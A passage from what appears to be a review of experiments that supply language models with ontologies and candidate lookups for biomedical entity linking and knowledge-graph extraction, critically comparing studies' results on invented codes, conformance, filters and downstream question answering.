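Performance may have fallen because newer models have already learned most of the information UMLS contains about a term, so the extra text mainly interferes with extraction. If so, GPT-5 in particular should do worse with it. But performance fell for nearly every combination of model and dataset, so the way the system retrieved or presented the UMLS entries may also have contributed.

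PubMed also had an advantage on these datasets because both consist of PubMed abstracts. A search could have returned the abstract that contained the test sentence, or another abstract on the same study. Ordinary text also shows how authors use a term in a sentence, which a dictionary entry doesn't.

The linker is another source of variation. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026), a study of medical question answering, found that changing only the linker could halve or double the amount of UMLS evidence available for the same questions. Of the 17 systems with an explicit linker that it reviews, ten used scispaCy. Munnangi and colleagues also used scispaCy, but Bhattarai and colleagues used MetaMap, so studies that report "adding UMLS" may have put quite different material in the prompt.

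### Choosing from a list of candidates

REAL applies the two-step method to the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of the signs and symptoms of disease. Shlyk, Groza and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, show how it handles the phrase "skin tumors". GPT-3.5 extracts the phrase and writes a short definition of it. The system then uses vector similarity to retrieve the closest three of 18,536 HPO entries:

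| HPO entry | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Neoplasm of the skin | 0.933 |
| Abnormality of the skin | 0.897 |
| Cutaneous melanoma | 0.894 |

GPT-3.5 then receives the ID, name and definition of each candidate. It chooses "Neoplasm of the skin" and rates its confidence as high. The system discards any choice with a lower rating.

Shlyk and colleagues compared REAL with three alternatives. In the first, GPT-3.5 extracted the phenotypes and wrote their identifiers in a single answer. The second always took the top retrieved candidate. The third was SPIRES, from *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield and colleagues, 2024), in which the language model extracts phrases to fill a template and a separate program looks up their identifiers. The table shows the results on 228 abstracts, counting each concept once per document.

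| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| SPIRES | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| REAL, top candidate | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| REAL, GPT-3.5 chooses | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Taking the top candidate raised F1 by 28 points over GPT-3.5 alone, and letting GPT-3.5 choose among the candidates added 12 more, all through higher precision. REAL also splits the work into separate prompts, so the lookup alone does not explain the 28-point gain. On a second dataset of 454 clinical observations, F1 rose from 0.29 with GPT-3.5 alone to 0.66 with REAL.

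The right entry was among the three candidates for about 65% of the concepts in the abstracts and 78% in the clinical observations. Retrieving more candidates did not help much. Shlyk and colleagues trace some failures to the definitions that GPT-3.5 wrote. For "scars on axillary lines bilaterally", the model drew on its parametric knowledge and mistakenly described marks in the armpits, so the graph search returned entries such as "Axillary freckling" instead of "Scarring".

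The annotations were also incomplete. REAL found "Uniparental disomy" 17 times in the abstracts, and HPO has an entry with exactly that name, but the annotators had not marked it. Some of the answers that lowered REAL's precision were therefore correct.

### Strong and weak linkers

The gain from having a language model choose the entity depends on the linker that produces the candidates. *LLM as Entity Disambiguator for Biomedical Entity-Linking* (Ye and Mitchell, 2025) had language models choose among candidates from two existing linkers: SapBERT, which compares only names, and ArboEL, which also considers the surrounding text. The table shows the percentage of names linked correctly, with GPT-4o as the language model.

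| Dataset | SapBERT | SapBERT and GPT-4o | ArboEL | ArboEL and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNormPlus (genes) | 19.1 | 74.8 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| NLM-Gene (genes) | 7.2 | 49.7 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| NLM-Chem (chemicals) | 75.4 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| NCBI Disease | 75.2 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

Many genes share a name, and SapBERT cannot tell them apart without the surrounding sentence, but it usually ranks them close together near the top of its list. On GNormPlus, the right gene was among its first 20 candidates 86% of the time, so GPT-4o had a good list that it could easily improve by using the sentence to choose between genes with the same name.

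ArboEL had already used the context, so GPT-4o had less to add. On NCBI Disease and NLM-Gene, GPT-4o introduced more errors than it corrected, which fits the break-even argument. On GNormPlus, ArboEL's candidate lists contained the right gene in only 66% of cases, which also limited how many errors GPT-4o could correct. The weaker linker produced a better candidate list, and combining it with GPT-4o gave the best result on that dataset.

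The candidates may not account for all of these gains, because Ye and Mitchell also retrieved similar training examples with their correct answers. If a test name also occurs in the training data, the model may only have to copy its identifier. *BELXTR* (2026) avoids this by testing candidate selection on sets that exclude such overlaps, which makes the task significantly harder.

More recent results with a strong retriever also show a small gain. In *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, to choose among retrieved candidates. On NCBI Disease, accuracy rose from 91.9% with retrieval alone to 93.2%, or about 13 fewer errors per 1,000 names. Removing the sentence containing the name from the prompt lowered accuracy on this dataset by only 0.1 points. The retriever was a version of SapBERT, which scored about 17 points lower on NCBI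 Disease in Ye and Mitchell's study. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable here, even for the same dataset and linker.

### Invented identifiers

Lookup should help most with identifiers. A model writes an identifier one token at a time and can easily produce one that looks right but does not exist. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier and Platt, 2025) found that exposure to an identifier was the strongest predictor of whether a model could link a term to it. Models almost always failed on terms that authors rarely or never use. The sentence a term appears in does not contain its identifier, so reading the text more carefully cannot solve this problem.

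*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three fairly recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were asked to find the medical terms in 68 hospital discharge summaries and assign each a code from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. In the lookup condition, the models extracted the terms, an encoder retrieved five candidates for each, and the models chose among them.

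| Model | Invented codes, no lookup | Invented codes, with lookup | Overlap score, no lookup | Overlap score, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 0% | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 0.003% | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 0.003% | 4.8 | 14.1 |

With lookup, each Claude model invented one code and GPT-5.2 invented none. Outdated codes also fell from 4–5% of distinct codes to less than 1%.

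The effect on accuracy is harder to judge because the two measures moved in opposite directions. For each concept, the overlap score divides the number of characters that both the model and the reference labelled with that concept by the number that either labelled with it, then averages the results over all concepts. This score rose for every model but remained very low. The published F1 scores fell, with Opus 4.6 dropping from 61 to 23.

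These F1 scores probably do not measure the same thing in both conditions. When Born and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the exact position of every term, it assigned the right code to 45% of the terms, yet its recall without the positions or lookup was 55%. That is hard to explain unless recall in that condition counts a term as found even if the model gives it the wrong code. The overlap score is therefore better evidence. A variant that gives partial credit for closely related concepts also improved with lookup, from 27 to 45 for Opus 4.6.

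Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing linker, and they used that linker's output to relabel the test data. They acknowledge that this favours their product. The bias matters for the accuracy scores but not for the count of invented codes, which depends only on whether a code is in SNOMED CT.

Much of this protection doesn't require retrieval. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and nearly all the invented codes had the wrong one. A short program could reject those, and comparing codes with the full list would catch the rest. Unlike these checks, a candidate list can also supply the right code.

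Other studies report very different rates of invented HPO codes. Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, found so few that they did not consider them a problem. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* reports that 34% of the 117 HPO terms that GPT-4o produced were fabricated and 57% had an incorrect ID. GPT-4o was describing photographs of 27 patients in that study, not extracting terms from text, which may account for some of the difference.

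Codes can be wrong even when few are invented. Shlyk and colleagues took their prompt for GPT-3.5 alone from Groza and colleagues, and the model's precision on the abstracts was only 12%. If few of its codes were invented, most of the errors must have been real codes that did not match the annotations, and a check that a code exists would have accepted them.

### Lookup in phenotype and medical coding

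SPIRES avoids invented identifiers by not having the language model generate them. In the REAL comparison, it had high precision but low recall because the dictionary it uses for matching misses unfamiliar wording. *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease* describes how OntoGPT, the software that implements SPIRES, leaves a placeholder when it cannot match a phrase, so that a curator can find the right term or request a new one.

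RAG-HPO returns the choice of HPO code to the language model. It stores 54,000 phrases that map to HPO codes, including extra wordings that language models generated. For each phrase in a clinical text, it retrieves the 20 most similar entries and asks the model to assign a code. *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* compares RAG-HPO with Llama-3 70B alone on 20 published case reports. It also reports better precision and recall than established HPO tools. The extra wordings address the weakness of dictionary matching, so part of any gain comes from a richer vocabulary rather than the model's choice.

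*Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions. A search engine retrieved candidates from 73,563 labelled concepts, and each model chose a primary care code from them. F1 exceeded 0.8 for 28 of the models, and a better retriever could raise it by up to four points. The results show that many models can choose well from a list, but the study did not measure how many errors the list prevented, because every model received one.

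Some systems use lookup results only when the match is close. The system in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* retrieves ten candidate codes for each extracted entity and has a small model choose one to replace the original code. If the best candidate's similarity is below 0.9, the system keeps the original. This limits errors from poor candidates, but an invented code can remain in the output when the retriever finds nothing similar.

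Models can also memorize the codes through training. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*. Exact matches rose from under 1% to 97%. After further training on varied wording, the exact-match rate on real clinical notes was 69%. The result agrees with Hier and Platt's finding about exposure, but a model trained this way would need retraining whenever the codes changed.

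### When the linker puts the wrong gene in the prompt

Looking up identifiers to prevent a model from inventing them can introduce wrong ones. *textToKnowledgeGraph* (James, Churas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts interactions between genes, proteins and other molecules from scientific articles. Before extraction, a linker called Gilda marks the entities in each paragraph and assigns their standard identifiers. GPT-4o then receives the paragraph with a list of these entities and identifiers, meant to keep it from making up identifiers.

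Five reviewers examined 67 extracted statements. They judged the statements correct, or correct but imprecise, in 62.8% of the individual reviews. For 40% of the statements, at least four of the five reviewers gave a positive verdict. Identifier errors often occurred because Gilda matched a name to the wrong gene, and the wrong gene name then appeared in the extracted interaction.

James and colleagues did not run GPT-4o without Gilda's list, so their review does not show whether the list prevented more errors than it caused. The errors it caused are harder to detect than invented codes. An identifier for the wrong gene is in the database and has the right type, so it passes an existence check and an ontology check. To find the mistake, a person or another model has to reread the sentence and work out which gene it refers to.

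## Experiments with ontologies as instructions and as filters

An ontology cannot leak an answer the way a retrieved triple can. In a fair test on French incident reports, adding definitions to a bare list of types and relations raised F1 by 15 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. Most other studies of ontologies in the prompt measured how well the output fitted the ontology, which is weak evidence that the source text supports the output. Ontologies did worse as filters. In the most carefully controlled test of filtering, a rule-based filter built around an ontology removed so many correct triples that F1 fell in all seven set-ups.

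### Definitions added to a list of labels

Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text*, tested open-weight models with two prompts on 80 incident reports from France's electricity grid operator. Annotators had labelled the reports using 16 entity types and 21 relations. Both prompts listed the names of the types and relations. The second also defined each one and stated which entity types each relation can connect. It defined "Power", for example, as an electrical power value linked to an operator's action or to a consequence of an incident. The table shows F1 for Gemma3 27B.

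| Task | Names only | Names and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding entities and their types | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Classifying relations | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The other two models in this test, Mistral-Small 3.2 and GPT-OSS 20B, also improved. Both prompts contained the same names, so supplying the names does not explain the gain. The models' outputs were scored against human annotations, not the ontology. The result supports the prediction that ontologies reduce type and label errors.

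Extracting whole triples remained difficult. With definitions in the prompt, the best F1 was 0.26 when a model produced triples in one step and 0.23 when it found entities first and then classified their relations. A triple counted as correct only if its subject, relation and object all matched exactly. Many French substations are named after towns, and the models often mistook the substations for places. Belfadel and colleagues did not run the whole-triple test without definitions, so it is unknown how much the definitions helped on this task.

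### A baseline that never saw the ontology

*OntoMetric* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect, but its comparison was unfair. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract reporting rules from five documents on companies' environmental and social disclosures. Its ontology has five entity types: industry, reporting framework, category, metric and model (a method of calculation). The ontology prompt listed these types, five relations, the fields each type needs, a four-step procedure and worked examples. The baseline prompt asked for entities and relationships in a structured format and provided none of this.

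The same model then checked whether each entity fitted its type, and a program applied six rules. One rule required every metric to have a code and a unit.

| | Ontology prompt | Baseline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Entities extracted | 364 | 729 |
| Entities that passed | 295 | 6 |
| Relations extracted | 350 | 940 |
| Relations that passed | 283 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues report that "semantic accuracy" with the ontology ranged from 64.8% to 89.9% across the five documents. The lowest score came from a narrative report on climate disclosure and the highest from a standard for semiconductor companies, which has structured tables and explicit codes.

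The baseline had almost no chance of passing. It used types such as "Standard", "Organization" and "Sector", and the check rejected any type outside the five. "Sector" may have been a reasonable name for what the ontology calls an industry. The baseline also failed for leaving out fields that it had not been asked to include. A fairer baseline would have received the names of the types, relations and fields, as in the French study.

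No person checked the entities, and the evaluation did not measure how many the model missed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that using similar models for extraction and checking could hide shared mistakes. Their separate compliance score, which ranged from 80.1% to 83.3%, averages the pass rates of the six rules. This average can hide the complete failure of one rule, since it would also be 83.3% if every item passed five rules and broke the sixth.

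### How far an ontology gets a model without examples

Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, put the ontology in every prompt. Their study therefore measures how well models perform with an ontology, but not what the ontology adds. They tested six open-weight models on 111 passages, mostly about atomic defects in materials for fusion reactors. They varied the format of the ontology, the instructions, the worked examples and the processing of the output, which gave 168 configurations.

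The score depends on the cost of editing the model's graph until it matches one that experts approved. Sbodio and colleagues divide this by the cost of deleting the model's graph and building the approved one from nothing:

distance = cost(output → reference) / [cost(output → empty) + cost(empty → reference)].

A distance of 0 means the graphs are identical. The table gives the share of passages with a distance of at most 0.1 or 0.2. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the test set, in which 14 passages contain nothing to extract.

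| Configuration | Within 0.1 | Within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without worked examples | 15.3% | 36.0% |
| Best with 15 worked examples | 45.9% | 67.6% |
| Returning nothing for every passage | 12.6% | 12.6% |

By the strict standard, the best model with an ontology and no examples did only slightly better than a program that extracts nothing. Both GPT-OSS models scored exactly 12.6% whenever the prompt had no examples and gave the ontology in Turtle, a standard notation for graph data. They probably produced no usable graph for any passage that had something to extract. With the same ontology in BAML, a compact notation for defining types, GPT-OSS 120B reached 34.2% by the looser standard. How a prompt presents an ontology can therefore matter as much as what the ontology contains.

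Adding a list of known materials and defect types rarely made a significant difference. Sbodio and colleagues suggest that worked examples help more because they show how the facts in a passage connect. The scores probably understate the models' accuracy, because a synonym counts as an error. But experts made the reference graphs by correcting a language model's drafts, which may have raised the scores for prompts similar to the one that produced the drafts.

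### Ontologies written for a single document

A developer can also have a model write the ontology. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an ontology the researchers wrote by hand after reading Volvo's 2024 annual report. They used the manual ontology on that report and on the first 25% of a report from Elekta, a medical technology company. To build the automatic ontology, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each report five sentences at a time and added types and relations as needed. The table shows the results for Llama 4 Maverick.

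| Report | Ontology | Relations outside the ontology | Subjects not in the text | Objects not in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Manual | 7.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Volvo | Automatic | 0% | 1.2% | 0.54% |
| Elekta | Manual | 10.6% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Elekta | Automatic | 0% | 1.5% | 0.28% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model tested, used only permitted relations with both ontologies. The perfect conformance with the automatic ontologies is less impressive than it looks, because an ontology that a model writes while reading a report will have a label for most things another model might extract from that report. Under the manual ontology, "driven by" counted as an invented relation even where the text used those words, but a model generating an ontology from the text can add that relation.

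This flexibility can make graphs harder to combine, because reports with separate ontologies may use different names for the same relation. Wesslund and colleagues propose testing a fixed core ontology with additions for each document.

The decline in unsupported subjects and objects is more informative because those measures do not depend on the list of relations. Wesslund and colleagues attribute it to the automatic ontologies being smaller, which gave the model fewer options to confuse and left more room in the prompt for the text. But they did not measure recall, so the model may have made fewer errors by extracting fewer facts.

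The checking method affected the measured hallucination rate far more than the ontology did. When a program looked for the exact name in the text, it classed 65.2% of Gemini's subjects and 22.5% of its objects on the Volvo report as hallucinated. A language model then reviewed the names the program had not found, and the rates for the same triples fell to 1.6% and 0.24%. Most of the flagged subjects were correct names that Gemini had substituted for a pronoun or an implied subject. Researchers who introduced an ontology and changed their checking method at the same time could wrongly credit the ontology with a 40-fold reduction in hallucinated subjects.

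The lower rates also depend on the reviewing model. People checked ten of its decisions and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

### Three prompts on Text2KGBench

*Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of prompting Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on both halves of Text2KGBench.

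- The search prompt proposes a few triples at a time. A second prompt scores them for support in the text and fit with the ontology, and the system abandons those with low scores.
- The schema-constrained prompt lists the subject and object types that each relation allows, and asks for a quotation as evidence.
- The relaxed prompt asks for plain triples, without scores or evidence.

| Prompt | F1, DBpedia half | Conformance, DBpedia half | F1, Wikidata half | Conformance, Wikidata half |
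|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Schema-constrained | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Relaxed | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The schema-constrained prompt had the most explicit rules but produced the lowest conformance. This does not show that the rules did harm, because that prompt used the original model, while the other two used a version trained on the benchmark's training data. That training probably taught the model the relation names more effectively than an instruction could. However, the schema-constrained prompt produced the smallest share of unsupported subjects, 5% on the DBpedia half and 2% on the Wikidata half, compared with 11–17% for the others.

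Training also complicates the paper's main claim, that the full system outperforms earlier ones by a factor of up to 2.3. The earlier systems include Vicuna-13B and other old models, and Tiwari and colleagues took the scores for these systems from previous publications. The comparison combines the effects of a newer model, extra training, several prompts and a filter, so it does not isolate the effect of the ontology.

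### Conformance without correctness

In the same study, conformance and accuracy diverged widely for some subjects. On the benchmark's film ontology, 98% of the full system's triples used permitted relations, but F1 was only 0.44. On the space ontology, conformance was 79% and F1 was 0.76. Tiwari and colleagues found that sentences about space often stated relations that the ontology lacked. The model extracted these relations correctly, but the benchmark counted them as hallucinations.

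A model can also use a permitted relation in a way that does not match the ontology's definition. *GraphMERT* describes a language model that used the names of UMLS relations but gave them its own meanings. A check of relation names would accept every such triple, and type rules would catch only those that joined the wrong types of entity.

In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, Xie, Fang and Hu (2026) measured conformance and correctness separately. Four models extracted triples from 9,978 abstracts about a form of cancer immunotherapy, using the same prompt and the same eight entity types. A triple conformed if its subject and object both had one of the eight types. Two experts judged a sample of 151 triples.

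| Model | Triples per abstract | Conformance | Judged correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.61 | 84.2% | 91.8% (80.8–96.8%) |
| GLM-4 32B | 3.65 | 72.3% | 97.3% (86.2–99.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.02 | 68.5% | 88.5% (71.0–96.0%) |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-8k) | 3.81 | 56.5% | 87.2% (73.3–94.4%) |

Conformance differed by 28 points between the best and worst models, while the intervals for correctness all overlap. If the sample represents Kimi's output, at least 31% of its triples were correct but did not conform, and a filter that deleted nonconforming triples would have discarded these correct triples.

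The shared ontology also did not lead the models to build similar graphs. Any two graphs shared only 6% to 11% of their combined triples, and 66% to 75% of each model's triples appeared in no other graph. Some of this reflects differences in wording and in how much each model extracted. But most of the sampled triples were correct, so the models seem to have extracted different facts from the same abstracts, which is possible because an ontology specifies only the kinds of facts allowed.

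### What CTIForge checks

CTIForge, the pipeline that Hakim and Song built for their audit of cyber threat extraction, applies its ontology after the model has answered. The ontology has 14 entity types and 12 relations. A program puts each triple through these checks:

1. It rejects triples with an empty field.
2. It repairs the format of technical indicators, such as internet addresses.
3. It tries to find a proper type for entities the model labelled "Other".
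4. It looks up the subject and object types in a table of permitted pairs. If a pair fits only in reverse, the program swaps the subject and object. If neither order is possible, it rejects the triple.
5. It rejects triples that connect an entity to itself.
6. It compares the triple with the sentence the model cited as evidence.
7. It looks for placeholders such as "the attacker" in place of a name.
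8. It checks the identifiers of attack techniques against ATT&CK, a public catalogue.

A separate step can replace the vague relation "related to" with a more specific one if the evidence contains suitable keywords.

The program logs each action as a rejection, a repair or a flag that leaves the triple in place. On 149 threat reports it took 1,069 actions, of which 79% were flags, 11% rejections and 10% repairs. Most of the flags lowered the confidence of triples that the cited sentence only partly supported. The repairs included 58 reversed triples. The type checks missed far more wrong types than they caught. They flagged 75, while about 600 entities had a type that differed from the reference.

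### The same triples with and without the filter

Hakim and Song ran each model once and scored the same triples before and after the checks, so that variation between runs would not obscure the filter's effect. The last column of the table gives the share of removed triples that were correct, meaning that they matched the reference.

| Model | Where it ran | F1 before | F1 after | Change in precision | Correct triples among those removed |
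|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | Hosted | 0.444 | 0.437 | +0.0125 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 0.508 | 0.491 | +0.0078 | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hosted | 0.442 | 0.426 | +0.0024 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | 0.424 | 0.408 | +0.0002 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Local | 0.410 | 0.371 | −0.0102 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Local | 0.431 | 0.383 | −0.0226 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | Local | 0.426 | 0.366 | −0.0298 | 69% |

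Where precision improved, the gains were small. The change in precision had a standard deviation of 0.0058 across five runs of MiniMax-M3. The gains for the two Claude models were smaller than that, so they could easily be due to chance.

A short calculation explains why precision rose for some models and F1 fell for all of them. Let P be the precision before filtering and q the share of removed triples that are correct. If the filter removes R of N triples, then

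change in precision = R(P − q) / (N − R).

Precision rises only if q is lower than P, meaning the removed triples are correct less often than the extracted triples overall. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 triples, half of them correct, and the filter removes 100. Precision rises to 454/900, or 50.4%, if 46 of the removed triples were correct, but falls to 431/900, or 47.9%, if 69 were.

The condition for F1 is stricter. F1 equals 2T/(N + G), where T is the number of correct triples and G the number in the reference. Removing triples raises this only if q is below half of the original F1. For the seven models, that limit lies between 21% and 25%. Even the most accurate filtering, on MiniMax-M3, removed 31% correct triples. (The formulas ignore repairs, so they only approximate the published changes.)

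With GPT-4o, the filter raised precision by less than one point, and nearly half of the triples it removed were correct. The true share may be higher because the reference lists are incomplete. This is a poor tradeoff, but the filter might still be worthwhile where a false triple does much more harm than a missing one.

### Why the filter hurt the local models

Here, checking the output harmed the weaker extractors' results most, although their precision before filtering was similar to that of the hosted models.

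The difference seems to come from how the models assigned entity types. Entity-type conflicts accounted for 33–37% of the filter's actions on the local models, compared with 9–18% on the hosted ones. Suppose a model extracts (Novartis, acquired, Chiron) but labels Chiron a product. A rule that "acquired" must connect two companies would reject the triple, although the fact is right. Hakim and Song wrote their rules while working with output from strong models, which followed the ontology's types more closely. Their scoring ignores entity types, so it counts such a rejection purely as a loss. The rejection might be less harmful to someone who also needs correct types.

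The local models also differed from the hosted ones in size, in how they chose each token and in some details of the prompt. To separate some of these factors, Hakim and Song ran Qwen2.5-7B both locally and through a hosted service. With each set-up, they tried greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling at a low temperature, which allows slight variation. The filter lowered precision in both local runs and raised it in both hosted runs. Moving from local to hosted changed the filter's effect by 0.0214, about four times the normal variation between runs, while the decoding method made little difference. Of the triples the filter removed, 55% were correct in the local set-up and 42% in the hosted one.

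So a filter can improve a model's results in one installation and worsen them in another, even when the weights and prompt are the same. The test covers only one model and does not identify which feature of the installation caused the difference. Possible causes are numerical precision and the way the software formats the prompt. A developer cannot assume that a filter that worked in a published test will work elsewhere, even with the same model.

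Hakim and Song prefer flagging doubtful triples to deleting them, because flagging preserves the correct ones. However, they have not shown that a flagged triple is more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one.

### Agreement and model judges as filters

Tiwari and colleagues also filter their triples, but without using type rules or any other part of the ontology. Their validator accepts a triple if at least two of the three prompts produced it and its subject and object closely match the text. Otherwise, the triple can pass if a quotation contains its parts or if its names match the text more loosely.

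With all three prompts combined, the validator raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.69 on the DBpedia half of the benchmark and from 0.52 to 0.54 on the Wikidata half. The share of unsupported objects fell from 18% to 16% on DBpedia and from 15% to 5% on Wikidata. Much of this improvement came from removing noise that the schema-constrained prompt had added. The search and relaxed prompts together scored 0.68 on the DBpedia half without a validator, and the search prompt alone matched the full system's 0.54 on the Wikidata half.

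The validator also increased the share of unsupported subjects, from 9% to 12% and from 10% to 17%. A filter cannot add triples, so it must have removed a larger proportion of the triples whose subjects were in the text than of those whose subjects were not. Because the loosest condition depends on matching names, a false relation between two names in the sentence can still pass.

Agreement between different models is a stricter test, which Xie and colleagues evaluated by checking triples against public databases of gene interactions, biological pathways and clinical trials. The databases supported 37.7% of the checkable triples from DeepSeek-V3, the best single model. The share was 35.8% when two models had to agree, 36.9% with three and 42.3% with all four. Requiring all four to agree reduced the combined graph from 95,981 triples to 1,086, and the improvement over DeepSeek-V3 was within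 the margin of error. New findings missing from the databases also count as unsupported, so this measure favours well-known facts.

A language model can also act as the filter by judging each triple. Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge 51 triples, of which the experts had accepted 48. It rejected all three incorrect triples, but also 18 of the correct ones. Used as a filter, it would have raised precision from 94% to 100% and discarded more than a third of the correct facts. Three incorrect triples are too few to show how reliably the model catches errors. The experts themselves agreed on only 55% of the triples before they adopted written criteria, and on 92% afterward.

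### Repairing triples instead of deleting them

Some systems report rule violations back to the model. *ANCHOR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one for cyber threat reports that handles ontologies too large for a prompt, including one with 419 entity types. The model first extracts entities and relations freely. The system then searches for the closest type in the ontology, and if no match is close enough, the model works down through the hierarchy of types. A program checks the choice against rules in SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graph data. If the choice breaks a rule, the model receives a report of the violation and tries again, until the result passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

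This approach could keep the triple about Novartis and Chiron, because the model could change Chiron's type from product to company. But the loop ends when the type satisfies the rules, even if it is wrong. Kim and colleagues report better typing and compliance with the rules than earlier systems, but neither measure shows whether the text supports the relations.

*Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikidata's rules to rewrite triples. The model first extracts triples freely and assigns a type to each subject and object. For each assigned type, the system finds the ten most similar types in Wikidata, and the model chooses one. The system then lists the relations that can connect the two chosen types in either direction, and the model selects the relation and direction that best fit the text. For example, it might change "directed" to "director" and swap the subject and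 object. A further step merges different names for the same entity.

Chepurova and colleagues tested the result on questions that require several facts to answer. With GPT-4o mini on 80 questions, they measured conformance and whether the answer appeared anywhere in the graph. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 mini built graphs and then answered questions from them without access to the original text.

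| Version | Conformance | Answer appears in the graph | F1 of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ontology step | 15.2% | 97.5% | 48.8 |
| Full system | 96.5% | 96.2% | 55.9 |
| Full system, nonconforming triples deleted | 100% | 93.8% | – |
| Full system without qualifiers | 96.5% | 85.0% | 39.4 |

The ontology step raised conformance by 81 points and had almost no effect on how often the graph contained the answer. The answers still improved by about seven points, perhaps because consistent types and relation names make a graph easier to search. Deleting the few triples that still broke the rules made conformance perfect but lost some answers, although the difference is within the margin of error for 80 questions.

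The last row shows most clearly that a graph can lose useful information without a drop in conformance. Without qualifiers, such as the year in which Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*, the graph contained the answer 11 points less often and F1 fell by more than 16 points, while conformance stayed at 96.5%.

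## Experiments on answers and analyses produced downstream

Graph context improves answers mainly when it contains facts the model does not already know. In a clinical study from June 2026, a public medical graph changed accuracy on exam questions by at most 3.4 points, while a graph of invented facts raised accuracy from about 22% to about 100%. Plain text containing the missing facts worked just as well.

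These experiments score answers instead of extracted triples, so the graph can contain the answer without making the test unfair. Supplying the answer is the purpose of retrieval in question answering, but in an extraction experiment it is answer leakage and invalidates the result.

### A public medical graph

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested four OpenAI models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They supplied facts from PrimeKG, a public graph that links drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, in two ways. The simpler method searched for graph entries similar to the question and supplied the triples attached to them. In the other method, GPT-4.1 matched names in the question to graph entries, wrote a database query, and revised it up to twice if it failed or returned nothing. The answering model then received the results. The table shows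 the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No graph | Similar entries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

Each test used 150 to 200 questions, which leaves a margin of error of 4 to 7 points either way, so chance could explain every change in the table. The full test did not show the pattern that the break-even formula predicts. An early pilot had seemed to show it, but the pilot had only eight questions. The weakest model gained 25 points, or two questions, and the strongest lost 12.5 points, or one question.

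Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the models had already learned the facts in the graph. This explanation fits GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4.1 nano, which got 29% of the questions wrong without the graph and gained at most 1.4 points with it. The database queries returned something for 82% of the questions, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru do not report how often the results included the fact needed to answer the question. Exam questions also describe a patient and ask for a judgement, so a model can have all the relevant facts and still choose the wrong answer.

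### Facts the models could not know

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then built a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, and asked 150 questions that could be answered from the graph. Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. A second test mixed 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease with 80 invented ones in the same graph. Both tests used the database queries.

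| Model | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, with graph | Mixed test, novel facts, no graph | Mixed test, novel facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.3 | 98.7 | 22.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0 | 100 | 25.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 | 100 | 32.5 | 100 |
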